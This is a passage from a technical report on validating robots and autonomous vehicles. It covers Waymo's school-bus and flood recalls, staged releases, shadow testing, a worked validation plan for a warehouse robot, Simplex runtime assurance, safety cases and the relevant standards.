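Training a judge on a particular robot can help a lot. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) reports that a trained judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings of the same type of robot. But on robots and laboratories absent from its training data, it separated successes from failures slightly less well than the general model it was trained from. Navasardyan and colleagues likewise found that all five specialised judges they tested did worse than their original models. A team that trains a judge therefore needs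 to check it again on each new robot.

Cropping the video to the area where the outcome is visible raised Gemini's score by 2.3 percentage points. Newer models than those in *FailBench* may also read the images better, but they cannot see a force that no camera records. In Abbas and colleagues' trials, the hand sometimes closed on the connector without gripping hard enough to pull it out. A weak grip and a firm one might look the same on video, but measuring the hand's effort distinguishes them. An ordinary camera also cannot see heat inside a motor. Some of the sources in *FailBench* include force or sound recordings, but none of the judges used them.

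### A failure that the trace records as a success

LangChain recommends checking the whole sequence of an agent's tool calls, since an agent can make a mistake along the way and still reach a correct final answer. On a robot, every call can return normally while the task fails. In an invented example, the warehouse arm carries its 20 kg box to a pallet with 260 newtons of force on each pad, slightly more than the 245 it needs.

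| Time | Call trace | Sensor and motor records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | "Grip" returns "closed" | Grip 260 N, wrist load still zero |
| 2.0 s | "Move to pallet" begins | Wrist load 196 N, gripper motor getting hotter |
| 3.1 s | No entry | Electronics cut the hot motor's current by 15%; grip falls to 221 N and the box starts to slide |
| 3.6 s | No entry | Wrist load falls to zero |
| 6.0 s | "Move to pallet" returns "arrived" | Wrist load zero |
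| 6.5 s | "Release" returns "open" | Pads open on nothing |

The trace contains three successful calls in the right order, but the box is on the floor. A simple check on the wrist load would have caught the failure, and the half second while the box slid might have been enough time to tighten the grip or lower the arm.

As on a test rig, the records need a common clock. If the wrist sensor's clock runs 0.2 seconds behind the gripper's, the box will appear to have slipped before the current was cut, and engineers might look for a fault in the pads instead of the cooling.

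The records also arrive at different rates. The arm may report its joint angles 1,000 times a second, its cameras 30 times and its motor temperatures once. A log has to keep the time of each measurement, because pairing each image with the most recent temperature can hide when the motor reached its limit. Abbas and colleagues synchronised the hand, arm and camera data at 30 records a second. That rate was enough for their training data, but it could miss a force that rises and falls within 10 milliseconds.

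A log should contain both commands and measurements. SmolVLA can return every output on time while the arm stays still, and only the joint angles show that it didn't move. The log should also identify the parts and settings used. One of Abbas and colleagues' systems kept 80–100% of its successes when they changed the lighting or background, but a socket with a tighter fit cut its success rate to 0–40%. Their threshold for a firm enough grip varied between 10 and 120 over the project. Without a record of the socket's part number and the grip threshold, an engineer could not explain why the same policy succeeded one week and failed the next.

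### Changing the prompt

LangChain describes a guardrail in its documentation assistant that blocked questions about a newly launched product. The team found the mistake in traces and corrected it by changing a prompt. They could immediately test the new wording on exactly the same questions that had been blocked.

Telling an 80% success rate from 90% takes roughly 200 attempts per wording. If each attempt on a robot takes two minutes including the reset, that is almost seven hours for each wording. Heat and wear also change the gripper during the tests, so the last wording is tested on a slightly different machine from the first.

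Teams are therefore tempted to try many wordings a few times each, but the best score then mostly reflects luck. Suppose ten wordings all have a true success rate of 80%, and the team tries each one ten times. The chance that a particular wording succeeds every time is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)¹⁰, or about 68%. Testing the wordings in simulation first and trying only the best few on the robot reduces the number of robot trials, as long as the simulator ranks the wordings correctly.

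Many faults also can't be fixed by changing a prompt. Several of the policies that Abbas and colleagues tested take no written instructions. The biggest improvements came from changing a policy's inputs or outputs. Cropping one policy's 3D sensor data to the area around the task raised its success rate at picking up the connector from 0% to 100%.

### Guardrails for words and for motion

The guardrails that LangChain describes remove names, phone numbers and passwords from requests. A text guardrail could make a robot refuse an order to hit someone, but dangerous movements mostly follow from harmless instructions, as when Google DeepMind's simulated robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. The danger of carrying out "Move the box to the pallet" depends on the arm's speed and where people are standing, which the text doesn't include. If the loaded arm behaves like a moving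 mass of 50 kg, it carries 1.6 joules at 0.25 metres per second and 100 joules at 2 metres per second.

A guardrail for a machine therefore has to check the planned motion. The rule-based planner inside PDM-Hybrid does this. If it expects its best path to cause a collision within two seconds, it replaces that path with emergency braking. At a speed v, a stationary obstacle two seconds ahead is 2v away, and a car that brakes at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. It stops in time if

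v²/2a ≤ 2v, or v ≤ 4a

On a dry road, where a car can slow by about 8 metres per second every second, the rule works up to 115 km/h. On a wet road that halves the braking, it works only up to 58 km/h, and any delay in the brakes lowers both limits. The rule also assumes that other road users keep their speed and direction. The simulator supplied their exact positions, but on a real car, any error in the sensors or forecasts would affect the rule.

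### Where the tools still help

Much of what a robot does before it moves can be tested as text. Suppose the instruction is "Put both red boxes on the pallet, the heavier one first." The correct plan does not depend on friction, so a team can store the instruction and a list of boxes with their weights in an evaluation set. Plain code can check that the plan includes only red boxes and starts with the heavier one. If the team reruns these tests on every version, it can see which change made a passing test fail. LangChain's method of checking the order of tool calls works here without changes.

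Model judges are also more useful for this kind of mistake. Navasardyan and colleagues noticed that judges mostly caught errors such as picking up an object of the wrong colour, but did not count how often. Codevilla and colleagues note that recorded images work well for testing separate parts of a driving system, such as pedestrian detection, because the result does not depend on what the car does next.

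Fixed tests can also serve as warnings within one family of models. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together, along a predictable curve, as developers trained one type of model with more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different types of model. A sudden drop in a new policy version's performance on old recordings is a good reason to investigate before loading it onto the arm, while a better score is a reason to start physical trials.

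A plan can also become wrong halfway through. Once the heavier box has slipped, the robot might need to stop and call someone rather than fetch the lighter one. A text test can cover that decision if the team adds "the first box is on the floor" to the input. On the real robot, that information has to come from a camera or the wrist sensor, because the call trace still records the box as delivered.

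## Can a machine's software be patched like a website?

If engineers find a box on the floor that a robot arm's log records as delivered, they have to correct the software on every arm that runs it. On a website, they would send a new version to a small share of the traffic or roll back to the last version that worked. Robot and vehicle companies can do both, but both methods depend on early failures being tolerable, on someone noticing them quickly, and on a rollback undoing them.

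### What a staged release relies on

A canary release reduces the number of failures but not their severity, so it suits a machine only if the worst possible failure among the first few units is acceptable. The company also has to notice the failure, which is difficult when the dangerous situation is rare.

Waymo's robotaxis drove about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo later linked 12 traffic citations over about seven weeks to a single software fault, a rate of roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If only 5% of the fleet had run the faulty release, those cars would have covered 100,000 miles a week and received one citation every 12 weeks on average. A four-week trial would have had a 71% chance of producing no citations.

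Citations are a crude way to detect failures because many violations go unpunished. A company can search its own recordings for every stopped school bus and count failures per bus instead of per mile. But engineers have to think to look for school buses, and vehicles on trial during the summer holidays would encounter very few.

Rolling back is also slower on a machine. A web team can redirect traffic to servers that still run the old version, while a car first has to finish its trip and park. The old software may also no longer match the hardware. If technicians fitted new gripper pads and recalibrated the force sensor for the new version, the old version could measure grip force incorrectly. Rolling back would also restore any faults the new version had fixed.

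Every machine that runs a faulty release has the same defect, whereas a careless human driver affects one car and a bad batch of brake hoses may affect only part of a fleet. Waymo's recall reports put the share of recalled vehicles with the defect at 100%. Identical software also tends to fail in the same place. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five events on one day in April 2026 in which its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On one day in May, seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

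### An update that changed how cars treat school buses

US drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behaviour to an earlier software update.

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features predate the release of 20 August 2025, which introduced the fault by changing how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterward, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the path.

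Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. The first event it knows of occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring, and police issued no citation. NHTSA gives the same date for an Atlanta incident in which a driverless Waymo car stopped and then drove around the front of a bus, close to children who were getting off. A media report about the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October.

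In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in such events and found the fault. On 30 October, the company decided to fix it without waiting for the next regular release. It installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November.

The staged installation made the fix hard to judge from outside. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the city's school district dated 20 November, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five, including one with a student still in the road, came after a 5 November letter in which, according to the district, Waymo had said that updates were in place. But some of those cars may not have had the new software yet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the software version each car was running at the time of each incident.

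The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo kept driving and, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

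When Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, all of them already had the new software, so the recall required no further work on the cars. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault and said that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians had kept working. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps to show whether the cars are more dangerous than the drivers they replace, but not whether a release is worse than the one before. By Waymo's own account, this release was worse than the previous one around school buses.

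### Did the fix work?

On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the update was complete, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

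The November update was meant to make cars wait for the bus rather than keep traffic moving. In January the car waited until a person gave it a wrong answer. After the Cruise crash, Koopman recommended that cars wait for remote staff before moving, but this incident shows that remote help can fail too. The wrong answer does not explain the other incidents. The NTSB was also examining one from 14 January, on a route for students with special needs, and had not determined a probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March.

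On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

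These incidents show that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update, which may still have helped. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 13 in the next 30 school weeks. Most would have come after the update was complete, even though the weekly rate had fallen by two thirds. Outsiders would need the number of incidents and the number of school buses the cars met in each period to calculate the real rates. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

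Bot Mutiny also quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the January incident suggests that changing the car's software may not be enough. In its information request, NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include related software, hardware and data outside the vehicle, and asked how Waymo changes the screens its remote staff use.

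### Restricting the cars first

In two recalls in 2026, before new driving software was ready, Waymo limited where its cars could drive, which shrank their operational design domain.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles recalled | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Systems affected | Releases from 20 August 2025 | Systems from March 2022 | Systems from March 2022 |
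| First remedy | New software | Limits based on weather and maps | Limits on freeway driving |
| New software installed | 5–17 November 2025 | Still in development in May 2026 | 16–29 June 2026 |

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. It ended up in a creek in San Antonio, according to Claims Journal (2026). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the company restricted driving the same day at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads.

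A month later, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo used weather-service alerts to plan for floods, but the car reached the water before the weather service issued a flash-flood alert. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already stopped in San Antonio. A company can restrict service quickly, but this only helps if it can predict where the danger will be.

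Waymo also needed a second attempt to fix the freeway problem. After the Phoenix events, it restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how it learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, the seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

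Going back one release would probably not have helped in either case, because both recalls cover systems from March 2022 onwards. An older version without the school bus fault existed, but Waymo corrected the new version instead, 44 days after the first known event, and kept its cars on the road at school times in the meantime. Restricting the cars at those times would have protected students sooner, although some passengers would presumably have switched to human drivers, who crash more often on average. Restricting first seems the better default for a fault that endangers children at known hours.

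### How much old evidence survives a change

Before a company installs new software on a machine, it has to work out which earlier test results are still valid. Engineers start with an impact analysis, which lists the parts and safety arguments that a change could affect. This is harder than listing the lines of code that changed, because a change in one part can make another part fail.

Suppose engineers speed up the warehouse arm by letting it lift boxes with an upward acceleration of 2 metres per second squared instead of 0.5. They leave the gripper's code alone, with a force of 260 newtons per pad. The pads now have to accelerate the box as well as hold it up, so the condition for a secure grip becomes

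2μN ≥ m(g + a)

where a is the upward acceleration. With μ = 0.4 and a 20 kg box, the force each pad needs rises from 258 newtons to 295, and the box slips. The school-bus fault was similar in this respect: Waymo changed the prediction of other road users, and an existing feature began to misbehave.

Regression testing reruns old tests on the new version to check that what worked before still works. It would catch the weak grip only if one of the tests involved lifting a heavy box at the new speed. Catching the school-bus fault would have required a test with a stopped bus that the car might seem to be blocking.

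Road testing is harder to repeat than other tests. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the version of the software that the claim is about. Developers can extrapolate from the falling failure rates of earlier versions, but a new version may be worse than the last, so each one needs some road testing.

The old miles still have some value, because much of the car stays the same. Let c be the team's confidence that the old version met a safety target, and φ its confidence that the new version is no worse. The new version can miss the target only if the old one missed it or if the new one is worse. The chances of these are 1 − c and 1 − φ, so

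P(new version meets the target) ≥ φ + c − 1

If c is 95% and φ is 90%, the team can be at least 85% confident in the new version. More miles on the old version can push c towards 100%, but they can't raise this guarantee above 90%. The team can get past 90% only by testing the new version or by finding better reasons to believe that the change did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar levelling-off with a more elaborate method, but it covers cars that move to new operating conditions and leaves software updates for future work.

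If miles driven by earlier versions didn't count, a new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show, by the rule of three, that it does no worse than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. Waymo's fleet covered about 3.9 million miles a week in the spring of 2026, so this would take the whole fleet three and a half weeks. The 275 million miles needed to test the death rate would take 70 weeks. A company that replaces its software every few months could never collect that much evidence on a single version.

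### Running new software in shadow mode

Companies can gather some of these miles before the new software controls anything. In shadow mode, the software receives live sensor data and computes what it would do, while a human driver or the old version drives the car. Some researchers cited in *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) call this silent testing.

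Since the new software can't move the car, a company can run it on the whole fleet at once if the onboard computers have spare capacity. At the citation rate calculated earlier, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would encounter the school-bus fault about 1.7 times a week, compared with once every 12 weeks for a 5% canary. Each time, the old version would wait for the bus while the new one tried to drive on, and the log would record the disagreement.

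Someone still has to find it there. If the two versions disagreed once every ten miles, the fleet would record 200,000 disagreements a week, nearly all of them harmless. Software can sort them by type, but to find the problem, engineers must either think to check for school buses or notice an unfamiliar pattern.

Shadow mode is also an open-loop test, so, like a replayed log, it can't show how other drivers would have responded to the new version. Running two versions on one computer also generates more heat and makes them compete for the processor, so the new version's delays may differ from those it will have when it runs alone.

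Human drivers complicate the comparison further because they may take over when the software would have coped. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform that keeps the driving software running in parallel after a takeover to assess whether it could have handled the situation. This can identify unnecessary takeovers, but the result depends on how well the platform predicts what would have happened without the takeover.

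For the warehouse arm, shadow mode can show which box the new version would choose and where it would place its pads. It shows almost nothing about the grip, because the new version never touches the box.

### The case for frequent updates

Slow updates also have risks. Austin's school district counted an average of 1.5 violations a week, so another month of testing might have meant about six more in that city alone. Waymo took 12 days to install the corrected software on all 3,067 cars, and 13 days to install the freeway fix on 3,871. A fleet owner can correct a fault in every car before most of them have encountered the situation that triggers it.

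Small, frequent releases also make faults easier to trace, since fewer changes could be responsible. But if each release needs weeks of manual safety work, engineers will tend to save up changes for a large one. *Safety Factories* (Cârlan, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) proposes automating much of that work. It starts from the systems software companies use to build and test each change automatically, where the effort depends on the size of the change rather than the size of the product. Safety engineers, by contrast, often keep their analyses in separate tools and plain documents, and check by hand whether these still match the code.

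In a safety factory, the hazard analyses, test results and safety case would sit in the same repository as the code, in machine-readable form, each with links to the parts it depends on. When an engineer changed the arm's acceleration, the system would follow these links to the grip calculation and mark its evidence as out of date. The "safety build" would then fail until someone supplied new evidence. During development, teams could tolerate known gaps for a while, as long as the system kept them visible.

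The proposal addresses a real bottleneck, but it is a manifesto and reports no trials. Wagner's employer, Edge Case, is developing a product based on the same principles. An automated analysis finds only the links that someone has recorded. If nobody had linked the acceleration to the grip, the build would pass and the box would still slip. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that links must be detailed enough to identify every affected part without raising too many false alarms. They also say that engineers can verify safety only for the whole system, including its mechanical parts. The factory could therefore show which physical trials to repeat, but someone would still have to run them.

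Carmakers in many countries must already keep some of these records. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (R156, 2021) sets rules for approving vehicles whose software can change. Zastrow (2021), a presentation from the carmaker Stellantis, lists what a manufacturer must record for each update, including its purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it has passed adequate checks. For remote updates, Intecs Solutions (2021) adds that the vehicle must have enough power, carry out the update safely and inform its user.

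R156 also requires the vehicle to restore the previous version if an update fails. This protects a driver whose car loses its connection or power during installation, but it does not help when an update installs correctly and then makes the car drive past a stopped school bus. The United States does not apply the UN approval rules, so the main legal check on such an update there is the recall process, which starts after the software is on the road.

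## What would adequate validation look like?

To find faults before a recall, a company has to decide in advance what evidence would be enough for a launch and which results would stop the launch. The plan below does this for a hypothetical warehouse robot with a wheeled base and an arm. The robot carries boxes up to 20 kg and takes spoken instructions. Speech recognition turns "Put the heavy box on pallet four" into text, an LLM turns the text into steps, and a vision-language-action model turns each step into movements.

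### Hazards come first

The European Union's Machinery Regulation prescribes steps that suit a validation plan. The manufacturer first sets the machine's limits, then identifies the hazards and estimates each risk from the severity and probability of an injury. It removes hazards by design where it can, adds protective devices for the risks that remain, and turns to warnings and training last.

The limits on where and how the robot may operate form its operational design domain. This robot may work in one hall with a level, dry concrete floor, among trained adults, at up to 1.5 metres per second. It may not enter the cold store or use the ramp to the loading dock. The regulation also calls for manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a worker who rides on the base or tells the robot, as a joke, to chase a colleague. Each limit needs a check, because the floor may be wet even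 if the manual specifies a dry one. The robot therefore brakes hard once at the start of every shift, with nobody near it, and stays parked if its wheels slip.

Engineers find hazards by asking what would happen if each function acted at the wrong time, too strongly or not at all. A gripper that opens early drops the box, and one that closes too strongly can crush a hand. They ask the same about the language model, for example what the robot would do if the model lost the "not" in "Do not move the red box".

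### Turning hazards into numbers

Take a worker who walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot approaches at speed v. The brakes start to work 0.2 seconds after the scanner measures the worker's position, and they slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. The robot then needs 0.2 + v/2 seconds to stop and travels 0.2v + v²/4 metres. In that time the worker covers 1.6 × (0.2 + v/2) metres. With 0.15 metres added for measurement error, the distance the robot needs is

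D(v) = 0.47 + v + 0.25v²

This is about 2.5 metres at full speed and 1.0 metre at 0.5 metres per second.

The grip has to hold the box during such a stop. In the worst case the cardboard is damp, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, and the arm is lifting the box with an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared when the base brakes. The pads carry the combined load, so each needs a force of

N ≥ 20 × √((9.81 + 0.5)² + 2²) / (2 × 0.3) ≈ 350 newtons

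The plan requires the gripper to hold the box with 400 newtons of force, but limits the force on a trapped hand to 140 newtons (an example value, since the tolerable force differs between parts of the body). To meet both requirements, the gripper first closes gently and measures the gap between its pads. It applies full force only if the gap matches the box's recorded width, because a trapped finger would widen the gap.

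| Hazard | Requirement | Responsible part | Evidence | Blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hits a person | Stops within D(v) | Scanner, safety controller, brakes | 30,000 stops on a HIL rig, 300 physical stops with a full load | Any missed or late stop |
| Gripper crushes a hand | At most 140 N until the width matches | Gripper electronics | 300 closings on a force gauge beside a box | Any higher reading |
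| Box falls | 400 N per pad with a hot motor, held by a spring if power fails | Gripper | 3,000 lifts of damp 20 kg boxes, 100 power cuts | Any drop |
| Model freezes | Stops if the motion plan is more than 0.5 s old | Safety controller | Frozen, late and repeated messages on the rig | Any movement on an older plan |
| Robot blocks an emergency exit | Never enters marked zones | Safety controller, floor markings | 3,000 spoken commands in simulation, 300 in the hall | Any entry |

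After a failure, the team has to find the cause, correct it and repeat the run. By the rule of three, 3,000 lifts without a drop show with 95% confidence that the drop rate is below 0.1%. Fixing these thresholds in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result just before launch. The plan also requires 95% of 500 test deliveries to succeed, because otherwise a robot that never moves would pass every row.

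### A simple controller that can overrule the model

No practical number of tests would show that the motion model always stops for people. The Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s, avoids the need to show this. It pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simple baseline controller, and a decision module chooses which one controls the machine. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance, so the machine stays under control even if the advanced controller has bugs.

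*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its baseline controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. In the warehouse robot, the advanced controller consists of the language model and the motion model. The baseline controller brakes the wheels, stops the arm and keeps the gripper closed. It runs alongside the decision module on separate electronics with their own laser scanner.

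The decision module has to switch while the baseline controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the machine safe from that state onward. The robot's state is recoverable as long as d ≥ D(v), where d is the distance to the nearest person or object in its path.

The module checks this every 0.05 seconds, so it needs a margin for what can happen before the next check. The gap can close at v + 1.6 metres per second. If the robot accelerates by 1 metre per second squared, D(v) also grows, at a rate of 1 + 0.5v. The module therefore switches to the brakes when

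d < D(v) + 0.05 × (v + 1.6 + 1 + 0.5v)

At full speed this happens at about 2.8 metres. The rule fails if a worker steps out from behind a shelf 1.5 metres ahead, because the robot is already too close. The safety controller must therefore also limit the robot to about 0.7 metres per second at such corners.

This formula is simple because the robot drives in a straight line. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge of a Simplex design. It describes vehicles that compute, while driving, all the states they could reach within a short time.

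Switching back also needs a rule. As the robot slows down, D(v) shrinks, so the switching condition soon stops applying even if the worker hasn't moved. If the model then regained control, it would speed the robot up, the module would brake again, and the robot would lurch towards the worker. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends a dwell time, a minimum period under the baseline controller that lets the system settle. For this robot, the plan requires two seconds with a clear path.

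A safety filter is a gentler alternative that changes the model's command only as much as safety requires. The robot's spare distance is h = d − D(v). One common type of filter limits how fast h may shrink, for instance to 2h per second. The spare distance could then shrink at up to 2 metres per second when it is 1 metre, but at only 0.2 metres per second when it is 10 cm.

Either method can disturb the learned model. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter's corrections can take a vision-language-action model away from the behaviour in its demonstrations, and uses more varied demonstrations to make the model robust. If an arm stops halfway to a shelf, the demonstrations may not show how to continue. The delivery trials must therefore run with the safety controller switched on.

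### What this saves in testing

Suppose the company accepts one dangerous collision per million hours of operation. Showing that the whole robot meets this limit would take three million hours of testing without a dangerous collision. With the Simplex design, the team can show separately that the model fails to slow down for a person at most once in 100 hours, and that the safety controller misses at most one in 10,000 of those failures. The first test takes 300 supervised hours without a failure. The second takes 30,000 successful stops, or 250 hours on the rig at 30 seconds each.

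This assumes that failures are independent, as with the separate sensor on the warehouse arm. The rig tests only the controller's electronics, so the team has to test the scanner separately, with dark clothing, dust and people who crouch. If the team has 95% confidence in each of the two claims, it can have at least 90% confidence in both. The target might also be too lenient, since a fleet of 100 robots running around the clock would have one dangerous collision about every 14 months.

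In the classical design, the safety layer only watches the learned controller and steps in when needed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds communication in both directions to improve performance while preserving the formal guarantees, under stated assumptions. In the warehouse robot, for example, the model could use the safety scanner's measurements to plan a path around the worker. But each new link needs its own analysis, because a wrong message from the model must not be able to delay the brakes.

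### Harm that looks like ordinary movement

The safety controller needs working sensors that can detect the hazard. A scanner mounted at ankle height detects legs but not a hand that reaches over the robot from a shelf. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was also a simple program, and one faulty sensor was enough to make it dangerous. The controller also needs a safe state it can reach in time. This robot can stop almost anywhere in the hall with the box still clamped, but a humanoid that needs power to stand cannot simply switch off.

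A collision filter also has to distinguish intended contact from accidental contact, since a gripper must touch the box it is picking up and nothing else. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) identifies the target from the attention inside a vision-language-action model, which indicates the objects the model is focusing on. It then tracks the other objects and treats them as obstacles. If the model focuses on the wrong object, the filter could allow contact with that object and block contact with the intended one.

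Other harmful acts break no limit on speed, distance or force. A robot told to "leave the box by the green door" may deliver it slowly and gently but block an emergency exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime checks mostly cover collisions and local manoeuvres, and proposes checking whether a command still lets the vehicle complete its mission. A warehouse robot with a low battery might follow a collision-free route and then stop in front of that exit.

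Several teams try to catch such problems through language. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which checks a command before the robot acts on it. Its evaluation used 230 expert-written tasks, 30 simulated scenarios and a physical robot. Even a perfect score on 230 tasks would be consistent with a true error rate of about 1.3%. *From Words to Safety* (2025) turns spoken safety rules into constraints for a mobile robot, locates the objects they refer to and enforces the constraints at every control step. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a learned critic to judge whether an action breaks a rule, and a second learned policy to take over if it does.

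These checks are useful because no distance sensor can recognise an emergency exit, but they bring learned models back into the part of the design that Simplex keeps simple. Where possible, the team should turn rules that depend on meaning into geometric limits, as the plan does with its marked zones. Marking the zones with magnetic strips in the floor would work even if the robot lost track of its position. The language check can then handle the remaining cases, such as a request to put bleach on a pallet of food, but the company should not rely on it where an error could kill someone.

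The emergency stop should not depend on language either. Shouting "Stop" may work, but the speech recognition has to detect the word over the noise of the hall. A button wired to the safety controller is more reliable.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case connects the test results to the decision to release. The top claim here is that a robot in this hall causes at most one dangerous collision per million hours. It rests on five narrower claims:

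| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can stop within D(v) | Calculation and physical stops | Floors that the trials left out |
| The program switches at the right distance | Proof for every possible scanner reading | Readings that are wrong |
| The electronics switch in time, even after a fault | HIL tests with fault injection | Faults that nobody injected |
| The model rarely needs overruling | Simulation to find difficult situations, then 300 supervised hours | New situations |
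| The hall still matches the plan | Field monitoring | Changes that nobody records |

All five have to hold. If dust on the floor reduces the robot's deceleration to 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 3.1 metres to stop from full speed, but the decision module still switches at 2.8 metres. The proof about the program remains correct, but the robot can still hit the worker.

Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, explain why neither tests nor calculations are enough alone. Tests are expensive, so engineers can try only some situations, and choosing a representative set is difficult and often subjective. Calculations can cover infinitely many starting conditions but usually only approximate how the system behaves. Both can also miss a change in how people use the machine. Their example is an automated insulin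 pump whose user eats without telling it. In the warehouse, workers might start stacking boxes that block the scanner's view.

Field monitoring therefore needs its own thresholds. The safety case assumes that the model fails to slow down for a person at most once in 100 hours. If so, the chance of five or more such failures in 100 hours is about 0.4%, so five failures would be a good reason to restrict the fleet to 0.5 metres per second and investigate. The same applies after a software update, which can undermine any of the five claims.

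A safety case can also mislead, because its writers want to release the product and a long argument can hide a weak assumption, such as Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots would respond to MCAS. An independent reviewer should therefore look for ways each claim could be false, and have the authority to delay the release.

### Which standard covers which gap?

No single standard covers the whole plan. Six documents address different parts of it:

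| Document | Subject | A question it raises for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in the electronics of road vehicles | What happens if the scanner's cable breaks? |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles without any fault | What can a working scanner not see? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Do the training data include damp boxes? |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in general | Which safety functions may use AI? |
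| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | How does the arm stop, and who can reach it? |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Which hazards does the argument leave out? |

The Cruise robotaxi crash, in which no part failed, shows why ISO 21448 is needed. The first three documents apply to road vehicles, so a robot maker can use their methods but would build the formal case on standards such as IEC 61508.

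ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and in the design of safety functions. The worked plan relies on the second. If a coding agent wrote the braking program, the third would apply too. Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a page by a testing company, notes that the report offers guidance, not mandatory requirements. A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow. Its third part, which contains examples, was at the committee draft stage when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

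Existing standards do not fully cover a robot that combines an arm with wheels. According to ISO's proposal for a new project, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance. ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. A standard for industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, was still a working draft when ISO described its scope.

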